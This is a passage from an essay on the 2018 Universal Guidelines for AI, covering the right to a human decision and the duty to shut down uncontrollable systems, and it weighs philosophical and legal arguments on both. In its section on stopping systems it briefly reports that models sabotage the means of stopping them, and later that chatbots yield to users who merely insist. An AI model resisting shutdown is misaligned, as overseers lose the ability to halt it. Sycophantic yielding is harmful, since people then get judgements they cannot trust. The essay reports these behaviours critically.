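# The Right to a Human Decision and the Duty to Shut Down AI Systems in AI Ethics Principles

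## The two provisions as written in 2018

Companies, governments, campaign groups and international bodies have published AI principles documents, which set out how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Some of these documents cover both decisions about a particular person that software has made or shaped, such as a refused loan or a prison sentence, and AI systems that nobody can control any more. The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, which a civil-society coalition published in Brussels on 23 October 2018, address each situation with a short rule that has no exceptions. Everyone has a right to a decision by a person, and an institution must terminate a system that humans can no longer control.

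No principles document binds anyone by itself. A campaign group cannot legislate, and a company can rewrite its own principles when it likes. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (2023) classes most AI ethics guidelines as soft law, meaning rules without binding legal force, and adds that most also lack adequate governance mechanisms. A principle starts to bind when a legislature copies it into a statute or two parties write it into a contract. The coalition's preamble calls for the Guidelines to be "adopted in national law and international agreements", which set them apart from some other guidelines of the time. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an inventory of ethics guidelines from around the world, lists institutions and governments as the audience for the coalition's Guidelines, whereas it lists the Finnish company Tieto as the audience for its own guidelines, published six days earlier.

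A survey summarised in *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* found the theme of human control in 69% of prominent AI principles documents, privacy in 97%, and fairness and non-discrimination in 100%.

### The coalition and its signatories

The coalition calls itself the Public Voice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, set it up in 1996 to promote public participation in decisions about the future of the internet, according to *Kanteron endorses the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the company Kanteron Systems. Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's president at the time, is the person most closely tied to the text. Columbia Business School's profile *Marc Rotenberg* says he "helped draft" it.

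EPIC came to the subject from privacy law and civil liberties. It had campaigned for "algorithmic transparency" since 2014, and in 2018, after the White House held a closed-door summit on AI, it joined scientific societies in petitioning for public comment on American AI policy. The Guidelines reflect that background in their vocabulary of individuals with rights and institutions with obligations, which, as the drafters explain, comes from data protection.

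EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels* (2018) announced that the Guidelines would be launched at a Public Voice symposium, "AI, Ethics, and Fundamental Rights", just before the annual meeting of the world's data protection commissioners. Packt Hub, a technology news site, described that meeting as a forum where independent regulators develop recommendations for governments and international organisations. Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, signed the Guidelines.

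EPIC announced more than 150 experts and 40 organisations as endorsers. About six months after the launch, OSA Archivum reported more than 250 experts and 60 organisations, from 40 countries. Rotenberg has since founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) reproduces the lists of endorsers. The organisations include the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the European consumer federation BEUC, Privacy International and the Federation of American Scientists. The individuals include the former chess champion Garry Kasparov, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard.

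The totals should be read with some caution, because anyone could sign through a web form, and the 2018 list of organisations includes "Nn3rBi4GwJMRk", of Fiji. The names are more informative than the count. They come mostly from consumer groups, privacy groups and universities, and none of the large AI developers is among the endorsing organisations. The Center reopened the Guidelines for signature in 2023, on their fifth anniversary, and individuals from 41 countries had signed by mid-November.

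### "A final determination made by a person"

The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has twelve clauses, each one or two sentences long. The second, headed "Right to Human Determination", reads in full: "All individuals have the right to a final determination made by a person."

The right applies to "all individuals", regardless of citizenship or how much is at stake. The clause does not specify what the person is to determine, so readers have to infer it from the preceding clause on transparency, which gives people a right to know the basis of "an AI decision that concerns them". The preamble gives a little more context by listing fields where data analysis has serious consequences: employment, housing, credit, commerce and criminal sentencing.

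"Final" means that the human decision must come last. Software can score applicants, rank them or recommend a refusal, as long as a person decides afterward. The clause rules out solely automated decisions (those made with no meaningful human involvement) that are never reopened. It does not specify how much the person must do, so on a literal reading, an official who signs whatever the screen shows has made a final determination. The clause also does not guarantee a better decision. The sixth clause separately requires institutions to ensure that decisions are accurate, reliable and valid.

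The drafters plainly meant "a person" to be a human being, though in legal usage the term could include a company. Rotenberg and two colleagues explained the phrase as a person "rather than an automated system" in EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), filed with the US National Science Foundation three days after the launch. The clause sets no other qualifications, so the person need not be an expert, independent of whoever installed the system, or free to overrule it.

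Read literally, this right is very broad, but The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) narrows it. The memorandum first limits the Guidelines as a whole to systems "that impact the rights of people", which presumably excludes film recommendations. It then restates the purpose of the second clause as establishing that individuals, not machines, are responsible for automated decision-making. It also concedes that in many instances it would be neither possible nor practical to insert a human decision before an automated one. A self-driving car, for example, has to brake or swerve before anyone could consider the decision. The memorandum maintains the aim of accountability in these cases, and says that "where an automated system fails" the principle should be read as requiring "a human assessment of the outcome".

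The memorandum considerably weakens the clause, which gives everyone a decision, by offering only an assessment after something has gone wrong. It also doesn't specify who may ask for the assessment. An accident investigator's report on a crash would seem to satisfy the memorandum, even if the injured passenger never requested one.

How far the retreat goes depends on what "fails" means. A car that hits a pedestrian has failed by any definition. A credit model that turns down an applicant has done what its designers built it to do, but it may still have been wrong about her. If failure means only malfunction, she has no claim. If it covers any mistaken outcome, a person has to examine her case to find out whether she is entitled to an examination, so the condition has almost no effect.

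EPIC's filing points to the wider sense of failure. It repeats the memorandum's wording, but its examples are an error passed between data brokers that leaves someone without a job, credit or affordable health insurance, and the statistically weak scoring of schoolteachers. Neither is a breakdown in the ordinary sense. The filing also calls the right "a form of redress" for people affected by an automated decision, which suggests they can claim it themselves. The most defensible reading of the second clause in 2018 is therefore probably a right to have a person reconsider a harmful result, with a human decision beforehand wherever that is practical. But the clause does not say this, and people who quote it without the memorandum present a stronger demand than its drafters were prepared to defend.

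### "No longer possible"

The twelfth and last clause, headed "Termination Obligation", applies to any institution that has "established" an AI system. Once human control of that system is "no longer possible", the institution must shut it down.

The termination clause imposes an affirmative obligation, meaning that an institution must act to comply with it, without waiting for a complaint or a court order. The Guidelines' ban on secret profiling, by contrast, only requires an institution not to do it.

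The drafters chose "institution" over the more familiar "organization" to stress that the obligations are permanent and ongoing, and they meant it to cover both public and private bodies that develop and deploy AI. The developer and the deployer of a system are often different organisations. If a software firm sells a fraud-detection model to a city's benefits office, it is unclear which of them has "established" it. The city can stop using the model, while the firm could withdraw it from every customer. The clause refers to one institution and does not explain how to divide the duty between two.

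The duty to shut down a system applies only when human control is "no longer possible", which is a demanding condition. It supposes that people once had control and have lost it. Control that staff have merely neglected is still possible, so a bank whose employees stopped checking a system last year does not meet the condition if they could start again tomorrow. The phrase also raises a puzzle, since a system beyond all human control would seem to be impossible to switch off. The clause makes sense only if control means the ability to direct what a system does, and termination means only stopping it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt AI systems, gives a reason to think that people can stop a system they cannot direct. A model acts only through the ordinary software that runs it, and people can stop that software by revoking a password or cutting a connection,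 whatever the model outputs. This is not guaranteed to work, though, as Perez also documents models that sabotage the means of stopping them.

A draft of The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), dated 9 October and including an invitation to comment, has the second clause word for word as it appeared two weeks later. Its twelfth clause has a looser trigger, requiring an institution to terminate a system "if it will lose control of the system".

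The final wording differs from the draft in two ways. The draft would have required an institution to shut down a system once it foresaw losing control, whereas the final duty begins only after control is lost. The final text also refers to human control rather than the institution's own control. Read literally, it would not apply if thieves took over a system, because the thieves are human, even though the owner would have lost control. The drafters can hardly have intended that. The new wording does prevent an institution from arguing that it keeps control by means of another machine.

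Some of the lost foresight reappears elsewhere in the final text. The October draft had no duty to assess a system before use, but the final fifth clause allows deployment only after "an adequate evaluation" of a system's purpose, benefits and risks. The memorandum extends the assessment into deployment and adds that a project "should not move forward" if the assessment reveals substantial risks. The eighth clause, on systems that direct or control physical devices, gained a requirement to implement safety controls. Other edits weakened protections. A ban on any national score for citizens was narrowed to a "general-purpose" score, "bias" became "unfair bias", and a limit on reusing data for new purposes disappeared.

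The twelfth clause, on termination, applies when humans lose control of a system. Error or bias alone does not trigger it. For example, EPIC's filing cites Amazon's experimental recruiting software, which learned from the records of past employees, most of them men, and disfavoured women. Amazon was able to scrap the tool, which is good evidence that it was under human control throughout, so the clause would never have applied.

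Other clauses cover a system like that. The fourth forbids unfair bias and impermissible discrimination, the sixth requires valid decisions, and the seventh requires relevant data of good quality. The eighth covers systems that are controllable but physically dangerous, and the ninth, on cybersecurity, covers systems that attackers could exploit. None of these five specifies shutdown as the remedy, and an institution could presumably comply by repairing the system. The only other clauses that imply shutting a system down are the bans on secret profiling and on general-purpose citizen scores. They forbid institutions and governments to "establish or maintain" such systems, so an existing one must be shut down even if its operators can control it.

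EPIC itself soon read the termination clause more widely. It maintains in its filing that, in personnel matters, the obligation applies to decision-making systems that an assessment has found to be "unfair, invalid, or discriminatory". This is hard to reconcile with the clause, or with the memorandum's explanation that the obligation "presumes that systems must remain within human control". EPIC bases its reading on the harm that known errors do to the people affected and to society. That harm may be a good reason to shut a system down, but a duty based on it is different from the one in the twelfth clause. One could connect the two by arguing that an employer who cannot correct a system's bias does not really control it, but EPIC does not make that argument.

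### Review, oversight and shutdown

The two provisions also differ in form. A person who holds a right can choose whether to invoke it. A duty binds an institution whether or not anyone complains, and it need not give any particular person standing to enforce it. Only two of the twelve clauses, those on transparency and human determination, are rights. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool could invoke the right to human determination and ask for a person to decide on her application, but the Guidelines give her no right to make the employer scrap the tool.

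Both provisions differ somewhat from human oversight, the term governments tend to prefer. For example, a bank might use a model to score loan applications. Human review means that a person reconsiders a decision the model has made or proposed, as when a refused customer gets a loan officer to look at her application again. Human oversight means that the bank's own staff monitor approval rates and can override the model or switch it off, whether or not customers can demand this. Shutdown means stopping the system, temporarily or permanently. It affects every customer, including those the model treated well, and does not by itself reopen past refusals.

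A bank can have any one of these without the others. It might grant reviews on request without anyone monitoring the model, or monitor the model closely and never reconsider a case. Stopping a system is also not just the last stage of oversight. Perez calls it narrower than oversight, because a stop is a fail-safe for when ordinary safeguards have failed, and broader, because a machine can stop itself with no person involved.

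Perez also sets out what any arrangement for stopping a system has to settle: whether a stop is technically possible, who may order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. The termination clause partly answers the second question by naming the institution. It makes the loss of human control the condition for shutdown but gives no test for when control has been lost. If an engineer believed that it had and a manager disagreed, the text would not settle which of them was right. The clause does at least make shutdown compulsory once the condition is met, whereas the principles that governments adopted through the OECD call for mechanisms to override or decommission systems only "as appropriate".

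## The case that everyone is owed a decision by a person

The Universal Guidelines give one reason for the right to human determination, which is that individuals, not machines, should be responsible for automated decisions. Philosophers and lawyers have offered several others, which do not all support the same right. Some support a rule that a person must make the initial decision. Others support only a right to have a person reconsider on request, or a requirement that some person answer for the result.

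The most familiar defence of human judgement is that people catch mistakes that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, find this plausible for now but expect it to weaken as the technology improves. They and others have looked for reasons that would still hold if a machine made fewer mistakes than any judge.

### Weizenbaum and the tasks computers should not have

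Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an early argument of this sort in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Ten years earlier, he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's sentences into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in the program and that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated therapy.

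John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked Weizenbaum in a debate what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's own answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum thought the question was wrong. He granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might even get some right, but they would do so on grounds that no human being should accept. He argued that people come to understand one another by living a human life, with a body, a childhood and things they are afraid to lose. A computer has no such history, so its intelligence, however great, will be alien to human concerns. He concluded that tasks that call for respect, understanding or love between people should stay with people.

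It is not obvious why the grounds for a decision should matter so much if the result is right. A defendant might reasonably prefer a correct sentence reached for alien reasons to a wrong one from a judge who understands him. Weizenbaum also relied in places on the fact that nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise, and somebody may still find out how. He was writing about programs that followed hand-written rules, whereas language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so it is harder to call their outputs simply alien. They still have not lived a life, though, and that part of his argument does not depend on engineering.

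His conclusion is stricter than the Guidelines, because he would probably have objected even to software that only recommended a sentence to a judge. He also wanted to keep computers out of whole activities, whatever the patient or defendant preferred, so his claim is more a prohibition than a right. It covers courts and psychotherapy but has little bearing on credit limits.

### Dignity

Most present-day defenders of the right appeal to dignity. They draw on the Kantian idea that a person has a worth that forbids others to treat her merely as a thing. They argue that software that decides about her from data cannot recognise that worth, because it has only a record of her. So when something important to her is at stake, a human being ought to consider her case.

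*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) makes "dignity" more definite by using the philosopher Moshe Halbertal's list of the ways people violate it. Humiliation leaves someone helpless, or without control over how others represent her. Instrumentalisation treats her as an exchangeable means to an end. Rejection of her gift makes her and her contribution superfluous. The paper counts opaque and biased algorithmic decisions as humiliation, and the replacement of whole communities of workers as instrumentalisation and rejection.

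Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, put the complaint more strongly in a lecture on automated public services. According to UKAuthority's *Judge sounds serf warning on digital public services*, he said that the individual "loses all dignity" under the control of machine systems. Taken literally, this is doubtful, because Tamez and Symons, who write about the dignity of judges, distinguish the dignity of an office, which can shrink, from the intrinsic dignity of human beings, which others can violate but not diminish. On their account, the complaint has to be that someone failed to respect the applicant. Software is not obviously capable of disrespect, so the disrespect most plausibly comes from the institution, which decided that her case was not worth anybody's time. This is probably the most convincing version of the argument, because it explains why a bank that gives rich customers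 a manager and everyone else an automatic refusal seems insulting, while a ticket machine does not.

But the insult then depends on the circumstances. If a hospital diagnoses all its patients with the same automated system because the system is more accurate than the doctors, it is hard to see whom the hospital has slighted. The humiliation that Aizenberg and van den Hoven describe also comes largely from opacity and bias, and a clear and fair system would remove much of it.

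A useful test of which decisions the dignity argument covers is to separate an activity's goal from its value as a practice. A robot could lift a patient out of bed at a safe angle and speed. A human carer who does the lifting also builds a relationship, and the patient's honesty about her symptoms may depend on it. By this test, dignity supports a human decision from the start in sentencing, medical care and disability assessment. A later review would be second best, because by then the person has already gone through the process alone. The argument doesn't extend to calculating a tax bill, because no relationship is lost when software does it.

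### Accountability

The drafters based the right to a human decision on accountability. Anyone who has power over other people should be able to explain how she used it, take the blame if she used it badly, and make up for the harm. Software can explain a decision but cannot take blame or pay compensation, so a person must be accountable for each automated decision.

In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (2025), a white paper for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the international lawyer Yuval Shany explains why it can be hard to find the person responsible for harm caused by an AI system. Designers, developers, distributors, users and overseers all contribute to the system, and each can blame the others, which ethicists call the problem of many hands. Because AI systems are unpredictable, it is also hard to prove that anyone intended the harm or could have foreseen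 it. Victims who cannot identify anyone responsible may lose their right to an effective remedy, which human rights law already guarantees.

Accountability does not require a human decision, because the person who answers for a decision need not have made it. A shipping company pays for the damage its ships do, even though its directors don't steer them. Shany himself lists accountability as a separate right from the right to a human decision, and suggests securing it through testing before launch, liability without proof of fault, and in some cases making the defendant disprove responsibility. These measures might well do more for an injured person than an official's approval, especially since experiments suggest that human reviewers often accept the machine's recommendation. The approval could even protect the vendor, because a junior official could be blamed instead.

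Accountability therefore supports the least demanding version of the right, in which a person answers for the result. But it applies to almost any decision, which is presumably why the drafters fell back on it for self-driving cars.

### Role-reversibility

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their argument on democratic equality. They hold that in a democracy, people who make decisions should themselves be liable to the effects of such decisions, so that the judge and the judged could in principle change places. A juror who convicts a neighbour of assault knows that she could one day stand trial before a jury that includes him. Citizens who judge one another on these terms are governing themselves. No court can put software on trial or send it to prison, so software that convicted someone could never be judged in turn.

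Their main example is the criminal jury. They concede that role-reversibility was not, in any strong sense, the historical reason for having juries, but they think it explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep it. They add that courts will be ready for robot jurors once robots are defendants. The argument does not depend on how accurate the software is. A sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez 2023), calls the argument deontic, meaning that it concerns what people owe each other regardless of results.

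The sequel also links role-reversibility to mercy. Someone who could have been in the defendant's place is more willing to be lenient, and Henderson and Brennan-Marquez hold that a humane legal system needs mercy and that mercy could not be automated, even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave that February, is more cautious. It says that justice gives people what they deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved and legal rules cannot fully account for it, and concludes that mercy will be "far harder to automate". This weaker claim is easier to defend, because a programmer could make software reduce one sentence in ten at random, and people could then dispute whether that was mercy.

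In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that democratic government needs role-reversibility, under which judges are themselves liable to judgement, while judges are human. But he disputes that democracy requires it in general. He regards role-reversibility as a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For instance, if judges are made liable to judgement in order to restrain cruelty and self-dealing, a machine with no career and no grudges might not need that restraint.

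A further difficulty is that some human judges could hardly trade places with the people they judge. No government can deport an immigration judge who is a citizen, and a well-paid official is unlikely ever to depend on the benefit she is withdrawing. If these roles still count as reversible "in principle", the reversal is very hypothetical, and if they don't, much ordinary human judging fails the test too.

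The argument from role-reversibility supports having a human make the decision. A right of appeal would not be enough, because the machine's verdict would stand against everyone who did not appeal. But this argument applies to fewer decisions than the arguments from dignity or accountability. It suits criminal trials and perhaps other cases where the state coerces people. A lender that refuses a loan is not governing anyone, so the argument's democratic premise has much less force there.

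### Individual justice

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022), Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A related paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), describes individual justice as the idea that people deserve treatment as unique individuals.

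A model trained on past cases cannot judge each person individually, because it works by generalising. Suppose a housing office uses a model to rank applicants, and the model marks down anyone who has missed three rent payments. One applicant missed hers because she was in hospital. The office could add a field for hospital stays, but another applicant may have missed payments for a reason nobody thought to record. A housing officer could take that reason into account even if she had never met it before. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) similarly contrasts predictive algorithms, which get their authority from facts about populations, with courts, which have traditionally tried to come as close as they can to the particular person in front of them.

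The hospital example is weaker than it would have been a few years ago, because a system built on a language model can read the applicant's letter. The objection to generalising remains, but it is harder to press against machines alone, because the housing officer also relies on experience when she decides whether to believe the letter. It is unclear whether anyone can judge a case without generalising, so the defensible claim is probably that a person can recognise when her generalisations no longer fit.

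Binns acknowledges two other problems. Individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, but close attention to one case can easily mean treating it differently from a similar one. An institution may also distribute human judgement unevenly. If the officer looks again only at applicants who write good letters, those who write badly get only the model's ranking.

Under this argument, software can handle most cases, as long as a person can look at the ones it fits badly, either on request or when staff pick them out. The argument applies where the outcome depends on circumstances nobody can list in advance, as in sentencing, child custody or hardship payments.

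### Contestation

The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend a right to challenge significant decisions that AI systems make about people in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They draw on due process, the body of American law that entitles a person to a fair hearing before or after the government acts against her, and argue that people need comparable protection from private companies. A challenge can correct errors, and it treats the person as a participant whose objections count.

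The argument from a right to contest a decision to a right to have a person hear the challenge needs a premise about what contesting involves. A person who appeals offers reasons, such as that the debt belonged to her ex-husband or that the rule was never meant for cases like hers. The appeal is a sham unless whoever hears it can change the outcome because the reasons are good. Defenders of a human hearing hold that only a person can respond to reasons in this way.

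The argument is weakest where it assumes that machines cannot respond to reasons, which may no longer be true. Language models do respond to arguments, and one could consider an appeal and reverse an earlier refusal. But chatbots are also known to give way to users who merely insist, which would be a flaw in an appeal judge. Human officials fail in the opposite way when they uphold nearly every decision they review. If sensitivity to good reasons is what matters, it could be measured in both, and the case for a human depends on the result. A defender could answer that a hearing also requires somebody to understand the reasons, but that is a different argument, closer to Weizenbaum's.

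An appeal is also of little use to someone who does not know what to appeal against. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* that opaque systems make it harder for people to detect, prove and contest discrimination or other bad outcomes. They therefore consider laws that rely on victims to come forward inadequate.

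People's need to be able to contest decisions supports a right to human review on request. Such review suits decisions that institutions make in large numbers, in business as well as government, because a bank or an employer can automate the first decision and keep staff for the disputes. It does not help a person whose harm is irreversible by the time anyone hears the appeal.

### Shany's proposal for a human right

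Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023) combines most of these arguments in a case for a new human right. It distinguishes human rights from the ordinary rights that a statute might give consumers. A human right belongs to everyone, nobody can lose it through status or conduct, and states must protect it, including against companies. Shany then looks at how earlier claims became human rights. Their supporters typically made moral claims, showed that the benefits of a new right outweighed its drawbacks, and pointed to broad political support.

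He finds that lawmakers have already defended the right to a human decision in the first two ways. Their moral objections to automated decisions include arbitrariness, discrimination, missing accountability, the exclusion of people from decisions about themselves, and the replacement of human beings by their "data shadows". They have seldom claimed that the right has broad political support, but he expected that to change as more countries adopted it, and judged the right "well on its way" to recognition. He describes the reasons lawmakers give, which may not be good ones. The abstract of his talk on the subject, in the University of Oxford's *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023), makes clear that he was not proposing a new view of how such rights should be justified.

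Shany (2025), in *How far can you go?*, thinks privacy is a poor basis for a right to a human decision, though it is the obvious existing right to rely on instead of creating a new one. Replacing an official with an algorithm does not fundamentally change how far a decision intrudes on someone's private life, since the official may have read the same file. He thinks human decisions matter mainly for dignity, participation and fairness. He also worries that courts have already stretched privacy to cover issues from police searches to air pollution, and that stretching it further would make it too vague to guide anyone.

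The white paper spells out the proposal. One reason for it is that AI systems may be unreliable, biased or opaque. This reason will weaken if the systems improve. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, already prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Shany's deeper reason is that algorithms reduce people to sets of data, and that it may be humiliating to live under the authority of machines with no real part in decisions about one's own life.

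The right would cover decisions with significant consequences, such as those on immigration status, welfare, jobs, credit and medical treatment. It would exclude social media feeds and special offers. It would also cover recommendations that people routinely follow, so a credit agency could not avoid the requirement by calling its score advice. Shany adds a right to human contact in sensitive relationships, such as those between doctor and patient or teacher and student.

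He does not require a person to make the initial decision in every case, and would accept effective human oversight or an accessible appeal to a person who can meaningfully reconsider the decision. His right is therefore mostly a right to opt out of automated decisions or have a person review them. He is stricter about criminal cases and life-and-death medical decisions, where he thinks institutions should not rely on algorithms alone even if the person consents. This is hard to reconcile with other parts of the paper, where he proposes a right of access to AI systems, notes that patients may have good reason to insist on machines that outperform doctors, and would respect a clear preference for an AI decision "when possible". He does not settle what should happen when a dying patient trusts the machine more than the surgeon.

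### Courts and offices that already follow rigid rules

A clerk who grants a pension at 66 and refuses it at 65 considers only the applicant's age and has no discretion. Hardly anyone thinks the clerk violates the applicant's dignity, which raises the question of what would be lost if software did the same job. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that automated systems that remove the need for discretion can bring a society closer to one of free and equal citizens, because discretion gives officials power over the people who depend on them.

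Defenders of the right can concede that the pension case doesn't need a human decision, because a person adds very little when a public rule settles the matter on an undisputed fact. Shany accepts automation for calculating tax and issuing parking tickets, though he thinks its acceptability may depend on an effective way to challenge mistakes.

This concession does not extend to systems that learn their own criteria from data. A legislature debates a pension age and publishes it, and a 64-year-old can plan around it or vote against the people who set it. Orwat and colleagues note that some AI applications keep adapting their decision rules as new data come in, and that personalised outcomes give people little to compare their own treatment with. Endicott and Yeung (2021) raise a similar concern about proposals to replace general laws with norms computed for each individual. They think some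 of the benefits are worth having, but argue that unrestrained personalisation is incompatible with the agency a state should allow its citizens and the agency it should keep for itself.

The people who apply rigid rules can also usually make exceptions. A police officer can let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor can drop a charge and a jury can acquit. Automating a rule removes these people unless someone deliberately keeps them. Sparks and Jayaram would have reason to welcome their removal, since getting a warning depends on the officer's mood, and officers do not give warnings evenly.

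The objection is strongest against the argument from dignity. A mandatory minimum sentence ignores the defendant's circumstances as thoroughly as any algorithm could, even though a judge imposes it. A defender has to say either that such sentences are also wrong, as many critics of mandatory sentencing do, or that the judge's presence matters even when she can change nothing. The first position is easier to believe, but then the complaint is about inflexible treatment, whether by a person or a machine. The objection does less damage to the arguments from accountability and contestation. An office that applies strict rules normally still has someone responsible for its decisions and some way to appeal them, and the right would require it to keep both when it starts using software to make those decisions.

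## The case for good decisions rather than human ones

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined most of the usual arguments for a right to a human decision and concluded that none of them justifies a general right. He thinks people who face a government decision have a claim to a good decision, and that where machines decide better than officials, the law should push agencies to improve the machines. Few governments have taken this view. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States among the authorities that have endorsed some version of the right.

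### What the right would have to mean

People shape every machine decision, because engineers choose the training data and the outcome to predict, and keep adjusting the model afterward. If some human involvement were enough, any software would satisfy the right to a human decision. Huq therefore thinks the right can only mean human judgement at a particular moment, after the machine has classified a particular person. The drafters of the Universal Guidelines faced the same problem with self-driving cars, and Huq remarks that they recognise it "awkwardly" in their memorandum.

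He also limits the dispute to decisions that machines could plausibly make. Officials make large numbers of these decisions and have plenty of data on past cases, as with welfare claims, bail and the predictive part of sentencing. Many of the questions that courts settle at trial fall outside this group.

### Why the usual grounds fall short

One possible ground for a right to a human decision is accuracy. American constitutional law guarantees only a procedure that keeps errors tolerably rare, not a correct result. A court that convicts "beyond a reasonable doubt", for example, accepts that it will sometimes convict an innocent person. An argument from accuracy must therefore show that people make fewer mistakes than machines overall, and Huq thinks the evidence mostly points the other way.

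He also doubts that a human decision-maker shows more respect. A welfare applicant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who decides quickly and may simply dislike her. Some users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. He suspects that the demand for a human decision-maker is little more than an aesthetic preference, which later generations may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay on his article, likewise predicts that the public may one day call for decisions by AI. The point about welfare offices is a good one, but it supports giving applicants a choice more than it supports using AI for everyone.

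The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, whose story he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, and she lost federal housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into the result. It seems obvious that she should have had a right to that official's attention. Huq answers that a reviewer who can correct the machine's mistakes can also overturn its correct decisions. Only people who have lost will ask for review, and some of them will have lost rightly. Huq calls this second group the Elizabeth Taylors, and a reviewer cannot easily tell them from the Catherines. Each one who succeeds may take a benefit from somebody who needed it or, in a bail case, go on to commit a serious crime. Huq also argues that new reasons make no difference where the law fixes the relevant facts in advance, as a speed limit does, and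 that if the system lacks a fact that matters, the agency should add it for everyone.

Huq's objection is strong against a right to a second forecast but fairly weak against a right to have someone correct the facts. An official who checks whether a criminal record belongs to the right applicant is unlikely to introduce many new mistakes, but one who disagrees with a model's forecast may introduce a lot. Correcting one person's file also need not delay repair of the database, and agencies often learn from complaints that it needs repair. Huq partly concedes this when he allows that individual reviews might help to diagnose systemic problems.

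Other defenders say that the state must give reasons and judge people as individuals. He replies that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, and that a model's designers build their reasons into it beforehand. He sees nothing generally wrong with predicting from generalisations, but he makes an exception for decisions about what someone has already done. Suppose a laptop displays a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes that it is blue now because of the odds, while a friend believes it because she is looking at it. If the screen had been green, only the friend would have believed something different. Likewise, punishment that rests on odds alone cannot deter anyone, because the evidence would be the same whatever the accused had done.

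Huq does not think this gives the accused a right, since deterrence is the state's interest. That conclusion seems hasty. If a court punishes a man because people like him usually offend, he can complain on his own behalf that nothing he did could have protected him.

The last group of arguments for a right to a human decision concerns its wider effects. Having to involve a person makes state power more expensive to use, which might be welcome for armed drones, and it may keep legal rules open to revision. Huq accepts some of this but thinks that individuals claiming rights one at a time are badly placed to restrain a government or a large company. He prefers audits and direct measures against concentrated power.

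He would still keep machines out of decisions where there is too little data, where nobody can measure the outcome that matters, or where the question is partly ethical. This leaves much of adjudication to people, so his conclusion is less radical than it may first appear. But his limits are technical, and he wrote before language models could draft a reasoned ruling. Those limits will keep judges human only if machines don't get much better.

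### What "well-calibrated" means

Huq tentatively proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a model is calibrated when the probabilities it predicts match how often the events happen. Suppose a model estimates the chance that defendants will miss their court date if a judge releases them. It gives 100 defendants a 10% chance and another 100 a 40% chance, and the judge releases them all. If 10 of the first group and 40 of the second miss their court date, the model is well calibrated. If 25 of the first group miss it, the model has understated their risk.

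A calibrated model can still be useless. One that gave all 200 defendants a 25% chance of missing court would be calibrated, since 50 of them do, but it would not help the judge tell them apart. A model can also be calibrated for a population but not for groups within it, as Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2026). Suppose the 100 defendants given a 40% chance are half men and half women, and 28 men and 12 women miss court. The 40% is right overall, but the true rate is 56% for the men and 24% for the women, so a judge who trusts the score will treat the women as much riskier than they are.

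Huq uses "calibrated" more broadly, and would apply it to any tool that has sound training data and performs up to the usual standards of its industry. He leaves the requirements of due process, privacy and equality for later work. Relying on industry standards is a weakness, because those standards may be poor. A calibrated score also does not settle what to do with it. If a court jails everyone with a 40% risk of not returning, 60 of every 100 people it jails would have come back, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

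It is also hard to see how anyone would claim the right. A defendant cannot tell from her own case whether a model is calibrated, because calibration can only be measured across many cases. Enforcement would depend on regulators or auditors with access to the data. This fits his preference for testing systems over reviewing individual cases, but it makes the proposal look more like a duty on agencies than a right a person can invoke.

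### People and models compared

Evidence that people predict worse than formulas dates back decades. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs up a case, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines a few recorded facts. He discussed a study by Theodore Sarbin of predictions of new university students' grades. The formula used only an aptitude test and the student's school record. Counsellors had both, as well as personality and interest tests, and interviewed each student. The formula was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

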